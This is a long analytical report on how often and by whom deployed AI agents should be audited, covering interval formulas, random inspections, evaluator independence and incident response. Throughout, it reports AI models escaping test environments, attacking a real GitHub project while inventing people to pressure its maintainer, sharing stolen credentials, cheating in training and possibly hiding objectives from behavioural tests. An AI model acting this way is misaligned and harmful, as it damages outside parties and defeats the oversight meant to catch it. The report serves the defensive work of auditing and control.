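How often a company reviews an agent's access can depend on whose account the agent uses. If the agent has its own account, the company chooses the interval. If it uses an employee's login, someone must review that account every six months, but the reviewer will probably ask whether the access suits the employee's job and never learn that an agent is using it.

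These standards cover accounts, so they apply to individual agents, but the newer AI laws mostly address the developer as a whole. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could satisfy this without confirming that any particular agent still has an owner. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of developers from 2028.

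Many duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to a particular AI system and its use. For example, an agent that screens job applicants will usually count as high-risk. Its provider will have to monitor it after sale and reassess it after a substantial modification, and the firm using it will have to watch how it operates. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Where an outside body has to certify a system, the certificate can last up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover the model and not the agents that customers build with it.

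NHI Mgmt Group's *How should organisations decide how often to recertify access?* suggests quarterly reviews for privileged or regulated access, half-yearly reviews for stable internal access and annual reviews for low-risk access. It says no universal standard exists for long-lived machine accounts, and warns that very frequent reviews can lead people to approve access without checking it. The article is unsigned and gives no evidence for its intervals, so they are best treated as common practice.

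### How long a bad agent survives

A company can calculate what an interval achieves. Suppose auditors check every agent every $T$ days, and each check has sensitivity $s$. An agent that goes bad at a random moment waits $T/2$ days on average for the next audit. Catching it takes $1/s$ audits on average, and each one after the first adds another $T$ days. The mean time that a bad agent survives is therefore

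$$W = \frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)T = T\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With audits every 90 days and a sensitivity of 50%, this is 90 × 1.5, or 135 days.

| Interval between audits | Perfect check | 80% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 68 days | 135 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 23 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 5 days | 10.5 days |
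| 1 day | 12 hours | 18 hours | 36 hours |

Making audits more sensitive can help as much as making them more frequent. With audits every 90 days, raising sensitivity from 50% to 80% cuts the mean survival of a bad agent from 135 days to 68, the same as auditing twice as often. Some bad agents last much longer than the mean; at 50% sensitivity, about 6% survive for more than a year.

The formula assumes that audits are independent, but an auditor who accepts a forged approval in March will probably accept it again in June. If a check always catches one half of the bad agents and never catches the other half, its average sensitivity is still 50%, but the first half survive 45 days on average and the second half survive until someone finds them another way. Auditors should therefore change their methods between rounds, for example by interviewing owners in one round and reading logs in the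 next.

The number of bad agents at any time also depends on their mean survival, $W$. If a fraction $h$ of acceptable agents goes bad each day and the population stays the same size, the share of bad agents settles at about $hW$. For example, if one acceptable agent in 1,000 goes bad every 30 days and bad agents survive for 135 days on average, about 0.45% of the population will be bad, or 45 agents in an organisation with 10,000.

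### Why periodic audits cannot replace live monitoring

The runs in Anthropic's four security-test incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A survival time of 135 days is about 95 times as long as the longest run. If a 34-hour run starts at a random moment and continues without a break, an audit every 90 days has a 1.6% chance of falling during the run. A daily audit would come too late for a 10-hour run more than half the time.

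An auditor who arrives later can still read the transcript and warn the victims, but she can't undo harm such as the installation of Mythos 5's malicious package on 15 outside systems. To interrupt runs this short, a company would have to audit at least every few hours, which would be very close to live monitoring.

Periodic audits are better suited to faults that persist. All four incidents depended on internet access that someone had left open in one partner's environments, and the earliest was in January. If the same mistake led to all four, checking the environments in February might have prevented the later ones.

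Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. Checking before each use is safer than checking on fixed dates, because no test can start without a new check. The same rule would suit an agent that runs rarely but can do great damage, such as one that closes the accounts at the end of the year.

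### What growth does to the interval

These calculations assume a steady population. If the population doubles every $d$ days and nobody retires any agents, the share that has never been audited $T$ days after a complete audit is

$$1 - 2^{-T/d}.$$

In the invented organisation, where $d$ is 30 days, this gives a share of 87.5% when the next audit is due after 90 days. To keep the share below 20%, $T$ must be less than about $0.32\,d$, so the auditors would have to return about every 10 days.

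| Growth | Doubling time | Never audited after 90 days | Longest interval that keeps the share below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented organisation | 30 days | 87.5% | about 10 days |
| Gartner's upper forecast | 82 days | 53% | 26 days |
| Average on Salesforce's Agentforce | 365 days | 16% | 117 days |

A quarterly audit is therefore reasonable for a company whose agents double in a year, but inadequate for one that follows Gartner's upper forecast.

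Reviewing each agent 90 days after its creation, instead of auditing all agents on the same day, makes the problem worse. A shared audit day reduces the share of never-audited agents to zero before it rises again. With individual dates, that share stays at 87.5% in the invented organisation, because 87.5% of its agents are less than 90 days old. A company that prefers individual dates should review new agents early, even if it reviews them rarely afterwards.

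Auditing all agents every 10 days would take about 1,000 checks a day by day 90. Checking only agents the auditors have never seen would take about 206 checks a day, since about 2,060 would have arrived in the previous 10 days. Approving each agent at its creation would take slightly more, about 230 checks a day by then, but every agent that went through the process would be checked before it ran. Even these smaller workloads are far beyond the team in the original example, which could check about 14 agents a day.

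Templates can reduce reviewers' work. Suppose a reviewer has approved a template for agents that summarise meetings. When an employee creates an agent from it without changes, a program can confirm the match and issue credentials within seconds. Reviewers then need to examine only the agents that differ from a template, plus a random sample of the rest in case someone is using one for an unapproved purpose. Fast approval matters because an employee who has to wait two weeks has a good reason to use a private account instead.

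### How long an audit stays valid

Brundage and colleagues propose matching an audit's validity period to how fast its subject changes. For slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, they suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year. They say the interval should also depend on the risk and on how much confidence people need in the result.

A certificate can carry an expiry date, or it can be "live", meaning that someone keeps the records behind it up to date and downgrades the certificate when an important assumption fails. Either way, it should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, and specify in advance which changes are large enough to require a new review.

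For the clerk's invoice agent, the approval might last until 30 September and name one model version, one set of instructions and two folders. A program could compare these with the agent's actual settings every night and suspend the approval if anything differed. The expiry date is still necessary, because the program can't check whether the finance department continues to need the agent.

Aviation authorities similarly require an approved organisation to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. This is harder with AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, because developers may update systems much more often and behaviour may change gradually. They acknowledge that experts haven't yet agreed on what should trigger recertification.

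Wang offers a formula for the expiry date. If the quantity that an auditor measured drifts at a rate $\lambda$ and she can tolerate a total change of $\delta$, her conclusion expires after

$$t = \frac{\delta}{\lambda}.$$

In Wang's paper, an audit result lasts until calibration error has drifted as far as the auditor allows. If the auditor can tolerate a change of 2 percentage points and the error drifts by half a point a month, the result lasts four months. Wang calls this time a "verification half-life", which is misleading because nothing halves. In Wang's examples, it ranges from hours in financial trading to months in medicine.

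The same arithmetic works for anything a company can measure over time. If 2% of agents drift away from their approved settings each month and the company will tolerate 5%, it should check them every two and a half months. But the company has to measure the drift first, and the formula is only accurate if the drift is steady. It may not be, because a new model version can make 5% of agents drift in an afternoon.

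An audit's validity period should start on the date of the evidence, not the date of the report. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks. If a routine audit took that long and its evidence was valid for 90 days, readers could rely on the report for only about five weeks after it was published.

### Events that should end validity early

Some events make it unsafe to wait for the expiry date.

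| Event | Why the old conclusion may fail | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may fix one fault and worsen another | Behaviour, with the agent's own instructions and tools |
| New tool or permission | The agent can now do things that nobody reviewed | Access, limits and monitoring |
| Owner leaves or changes job | Nobody may be responsible for the agent | A new owner's acceptance, or suspension |
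| Incident elsewhere | Other agents may have the same weakness | Settings and past records |
| Rapid growth | Many agents are newer than the last audit | The newest agents first |

An incident at another company can be a useful trigger for re-verification. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to investigate in July, and Anthropic found its first three incidents. If Anthropic had waited for a scheduled review, a partner's environments might have stayed connected to the internet for longer.

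Once a population has grown by 25% since its last complete audit, 20% of its agents have never been audited, however long the growth took. An organisation can therefore count its agents daily and start a new audit round when growth passes 25%, without predicting how fast the population will grow.

Too many triggers can overwhelm reviewers. If each of 10,000 agents changes once a month and every change requires a full audit, the organisation will need about 333 audits a day. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. One solution is to recheck only the part that an event affects. For example, when an owner leaves, the organisation needs to find a new owner but doesn't have to repeat the behavioural tests.

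The company can also exempt trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, but it should compare each new version with the version the reviewer approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one, twenty small edits can turn an agent that drafts refunds into one that pays them, even though no single edit is large enough to trigger a review.

Re-verification triggered by an event happens only if somebody notices the event. A manager may forget to report a new tool, and a provider may change a model without telling its customers. An approval that depends on triggers should therefore still have an expiry date.

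### Fixed or random dates

People who know the audit dates can hide what they are doing until the auditors leave. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control treaties. In their models, called *inspection games*, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch a party who may choose to break the rules between inspections.

Regular audit dates work best against accidental faults. If audits fall on completely unpredictable days that average one per 90 days, some gaps will be much longer than others. A fault is more likely to begin in a long gap because long gaps cover more days. The mean wait for the next audit is then 90 days, compared with 45 for regular audits, and a fault survives for $T/s$ on average, or 180 days at 50% sensitivity.

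Fixed audit dates can be useless against someone who plans around them. An employee could start running an unapproved agent the day after an audit, keep it for 60 days, and remove it before the next one. The table compares three kinds of timing, each with an average of one audit per 90 days and a sensitivity of 50%.

| Timing | Mean survival of an accidental fault | Chance of catching a 60-day violation that starts just after an audit |
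|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 135 days | 0% |
| One random day in each 90-day period | 139 days | 11% |
| Completely random days | 180 days | 28% |

Auditing on a random day in each period lets accidental faults last only about four days longer. But if the audit comes on day 10, everyone knows the remaining 80 days are free of audits, and a careful employee can wait for such an opportunity. The company can close this gap by adding a few spot checks on completely random days.

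The theory also gives a rough minimum for how many people to check. Suppose someone gains $g$ by skipping approval and loses $c$ if caught, and the auditors check her with probability $p$. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

$$p > \frac{g}{s\,(g+c)}.$$

If skipping approval saves an employee two days of work, and being caught sets her back a net eight days because she has to rebuild the agent properly, a check with 50% sensitivity must reach more than 40% of such employees to deter her. With 80% sensitivity, the threshold falls to 25%. Nobody can measure these gains and losses exactly, but the formula shows that a spot check of one employee in a hundred will deter very few people unless the penalty is severe. The company should announce the rate, because people can't be deterred by a risk they don't know about, but keep the selection secret.

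The right mix of regular and random audits depends on who is being checked. Inside a company, many faults are probably accidental, such as an approval that nobody renewed, so most audits can be regular. AI companies that review operator accounts need a larger share of random audits because they face resellers and fraudsters who adapt quickly.

### Anthropic's freeze of its training environments

In April 2026 Anthropic carried out a full recertification of its training environments because growth had outpaced review. Although this did not cover deployed agents, the problem was similar. Anthropic's automated tools reviewed all environments before and during training runs, and a person had to judge every flag.

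Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the error to several faulty settings in its production systems.

The freeze lasted about a month. During it, one group rebuilt the systems and the review process while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments and readmitted them only after repair.

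Stopping all changes made a complete audit possible. If the invented organisation spent 30 days auditing its agents while new ones arrived at the usual rate, the number of agents would double and half would be unaudited at the end. A company can similarly pause the creation of new agents while existing ones keep working. It should decide beforehand what conditions must be met before the pause ends. In a separate security effort that began the same month, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work.

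The recertification was incomplete, partly because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags. If an automated check catches 80% of faults and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, the whole process catches only 60%. With audits every 90 days, the average fault would then last 105 days instead of 68. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A later experiment suggests that such faults can have serious effects. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that its checks had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments it failed to remove contributed to its incidents, but it doesn't consider them the only cause.

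Repairs can take much less time when a problem is detected quickly. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating during the training of Mythos Preview. It went back to a copy of the model from before the problem and lost three days of training. After this summer's incidents, it again paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks to add a monitor for escape attempts, and at the end of August some still needed a manual review. The April certification was only a few months old, but the incidents had shown that the environments lacked a safeguard they needed.

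### A tiered schedule

The schedule below is derived by combining these formulas with assumed sensitivities. It is not an established standard, and a company should replace the numbers with its own.

| Tier | Examples | Scheduled check | Assumed sensitivity | Mean survival of a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agents that pay suppliers or change permissions | Thorough, every 30 days | 80% | 23 days |
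| Medium risk | Agents that read customer records | Thorough, every 90 days | 80% | 68 days |
| Low risk | Agents that book meeting rooms | Automatic, every 180 days | 50% | 270 days |

Agents in all three tiers would need approval at creation and an early recheck after any of the listed events. High-risk agents would also need a live monitor, since 23 days is too long to wait when an agent can do serious harm in hours. The auditors would recheck agents on a random day within each period and add a few spot checks.

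Suppose the invented organisation stops growing at 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 are high-risk, 3,000 medium-risk and 6,000 low-risk. The schedule then requires about 67 thorough checks a day and 33 automatic ones. If one agent in 1,000 goes bad every 30 days, about 61 agents will be bad at any time, but on average fewer than one of them will be high-risk.

With the same staff, the organisation could instead give every agent a thorough check every 150 days. It would then have only about 38 bad agents at a time, but nearly four of them would be high-risk. The tiered schedule is better only if one bad high-risk agent does more harm than about nine of the others. That is likely if the high-risk agent could empty a bank account and the others could double-book a room, but less clear if staff have put agents in the wrong tier.

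While the population still doubles every 30 days, approving 230 new agents a day takes more work than all the scheduled checks combined. An organisation growing this fast should automate approvals from templates before adding auditors, or limit how many agents its staff can create.

An AI company could put customers with reduced safeguards in the high-risk tier. Checking a million ordinary operator accounts even once a year means about 2,700 checks a day, so most of the work has to be automatic. If each check detected half of the bad accounts, a bad account would go undetected for a year and a half on average. To find it sooner, the company would have to rely mainly on classifiers, links between accounts, and changes in ownership or use.

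After a few rounds of audits, the company can use its own findings to correct the schedule. If agents go bad at the assumed rate, auditing the medium tier every 90 days should find about nine bad agents each time. If audits find about 30, agents are going bad roughly three times as fast as assumed. The company would then have to audit that tier every 30 days, or accept having about 20 bad agents in it at any time instead of seven.

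## Who carries out the audit and what follows a finding

Even well-timed audits achieve little if the auditor can't see the records she needs or nobody acts on her findings. People who work closely with an agent usually know it best, but they also have the most to lose if the audit finds a problem.

### Who can do the checking

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
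| Team that runs the agents | Everything, including what nobody wrote down | Very little, since a finding stops its own work | Minutes |
| Separate internal team | Nearly everything, if management supports it | Some, but it has the same employer | Hours to days |
| Outside firm or non-profit | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays, who chose it and who controls publication | Weeks |
| Public body | Whatever the law or the company allows | Usually free of the company's money | Weeks to months |

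A separate internal team is most useful if it can stop an agent without first persuading the people who depend on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a system's builders overlooked. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks at OpenAI. That pace is too slow for outsiders to recertify thousands of agents, but they can test whether a company's own reviewers and monitors work.

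A public body can be independent of the company and still have its own mistakes to explain. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a security exercise with Mythos 5, having deliberately given the model internet access and switched off Anthropic's safeguards. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one run it tried to add malicious code to a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused twice.

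AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and published a full report on 23 October. Because AISI was investigating an accident in its own test, a second opinion was valuable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic published a separate analysis on the same day. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

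### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

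Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that all of the invented organisation's 10,000 agents have owners. At level 1 she might read the register and ask its maintainers how they keep it up to date. At level 2 she might also export the accounts from the identity system herself and interview some of the owners. At level 4 she would have to be sure that nobody had deleted fifty accounts just before the audit.

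A level is useful because it tells readers whether an auditor inspected the company's systems or only read its description of them. But it describes how deeply she could look, and readers may mistake this for how much she examined. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and leave something unreviewed. An auditor can partly address this concern by publishing her sample sizes alongside the level.

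### What tests of behaviour can prove

Greater access doesn't let auditors answer every question. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI rules increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while auditors mostly have tests of its behaviour. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one without a hidden objective, so no number of clean tests can distinguish them.

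They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that each rule's evidence seems to require and the access that independent evaluators routinely get. All seven of their main cases, which include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, have this gap. They still consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

The argument is correct about a model that hides its objective perfectly. For any other model, clean tests are still evidence. Let $h$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and $s$ the probability that the tests would expose it. After a clean result, the probability falls to

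$$\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)}.$$

If $h$ is 10% and $s$ is 60%, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective to about 4%. If the model can hide the objective perfectly, $s$ is zero and the probability stays at 10%. However, nobody knows $s$ for an objective nobody has seen. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the size of the audit gap is also partly a matter of judgement, because they had to decide how much access an independent evaluator can reasonably expect.

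Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine the model's internal activity too. One technique is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Seth and Sankarapu say that methods for examining internal activity can't yet close the gap alone.

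For most deployed agents, the practical response is to certify a narrower claim. An auditor can't prove that the clerk's invoice agent has no hidden objective, but she can confirm that its credentials don't open the payroll database. That conclusion holds whatever the agent's objective is, as long as it can't get other credentials.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it, so it could find incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed.

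If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates still showed no report on the four incidents, although METR also publishes elsewhere on its site. The investigators may have needed an extension, or may still be agreeing with Anthropic on what to publish.

In the meantime, METR has published other work on Anthropic on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto can influence a reviewer's wording even if it is never used, and the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks.

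METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

Outside evaluators can also work with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

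### Embedded evaluators and commercial ties

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give similar access. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture's evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and talk to employees.

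The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it wants pooled or government money to pay for such work in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The researchers said evaluators should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

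Accenture doesn't appear to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. An Accenture evaluator who reports a serious fault in Claude could therefore hurt the firm's sales. Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That is a good reason to have the firm test models, but someone without a stake in selling Claude should decide whether the results are acceptable.

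METR has fewer financial ties. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, that people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

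In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than a veto, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

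Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk because a thief could attack the auditor instead of the company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This limits leaks, but it also means fewer people can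 check their conclusions.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is still voluntary. The companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator should therefore state which records she asked for and didn't get.

### Conditions for testing partners

Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's environment. Anthropic says its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had monitored some high-risk tests live but usually only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions, which apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

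By default, partners must run these tests in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. They should keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits.

Partners also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task often looks for another way. The prompt must list permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions. A statement such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and the model may then doubt whether anything it sees is real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply. During the test, a monitor given the limits must alert a person and end the exercise if the model breaks them.

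These conditions directly address the known causes of the incidents. Anthropic asks partners to commit to them, but those commitments can lapse as easily as an approval can. Anthropic could treat each partner as a high-risk account and inspect the environment without notice.

### Graded responses

A company should decide how it will respond to a finding before it has one, because otherwise the people involved will argue about the response while the agent keeps running. The grades below are one possible scheme.

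| Finding | First response | Before the agent returns to normal |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, but harmless work | Give the owner a deadline to apply | Someone outside the team approves it |
| More access than it needs | Remove the unused permissions | The owner confirms that it still works |
| Agent exceeded its task | Pause it and revoke its credentials | Staff find the cause and repeat the test |
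| Harm to outsiders, or agents acting together | Pause every agent that may be involved | A separate team approves the restart |

OpenAI requires responders to pause severe cases unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule suits the most serious findings, but an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions over a run of 10 to 34 hours, an average of about 28 to 95 every half hour.

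Automatic systems can act faster. Anthropic's new classifier for its test environments blocks a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. An automatic stop does little harm in a test, but it could leave staff unpaid if the agent runs payroll. A company might instead cut such an agent's outside connections while someone investigates.

Responders should stop the agent from outside, because telling it that it is causing harm does not reliably stop it. In reruns of the GitHub incident, a warning inserted beforehand reduced the share of runs in which Mythos 5 started the attack from 83% to 13%. Infobae reports that once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

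Revoking the agent's own credentials may not be enough. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with the others. Responders need to search the transcripts for every credential the agent found or passed on, and ask the owners to cancel them. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the attack so that nobody could simply restart the model.

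Staff should then correct every agent that shares the fault. If one branch's booking agent can read medical records because of a template, they should repair the template and replace all ten agents made from it. They should also check agents with different configurations. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models but one partner's environments, so replacing one model would have left the others exposed. Anthropic later scanned transcripts of its own recent evaluations and found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

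An agent's owner or a customer should be able to appeal. If the agent could do serious harm, it should stay paused during the appeal; otherwise the company can hear the owner before pausing it. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal by a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues want companies under audit to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Within a company, the clerk can likewise show that the auditor misread a log, but the inconvenience of losing her agent isn't a reason to change the finding.

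### Telling those affected

OpenAI's notification times differed widely in two cases. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and publicly disclosed its involvement the next day. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't report it to the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

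If OpenAI learned of the access in mid-August, when its review found the Australian cases, it took about eight weeks to discover the access and almost four more to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and the second was within OpenAI's control. Its staff may have needed time to work out what the agents had done while investigating many other cases, but a first notice needs only the date, the systems involved and a warning that the facts may change.

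Early notice matters because the recipient also holds evidence, which it may delete. If a government body deletes its web logs after 90 days, a notice on day 84 leaves it six days to save the relevant ones. AISI's response to the GitHub incident is a better model. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, then helped remove what the agent had left behind and inform the affected users.

Since the summer, companies and governments have begun to write reporting standards. OpenAI promised in September to produce a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it publishes and when. NIST's October guide is voluntary. SB 53 gives developers a short window to report incidents, but it mainly covers catastrophic risks and may well not cover unauthorised access to a government website.

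A victim can't use a promise of clear criteria to show that a notice came late. That requires a standard with a time limit in days and a defined starting point, such as the moment a reviewer first judges that an agent probably reached someone else's system. With a three-day limit and a judgement in mid-August, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare case around 18 August, still two months after the access.
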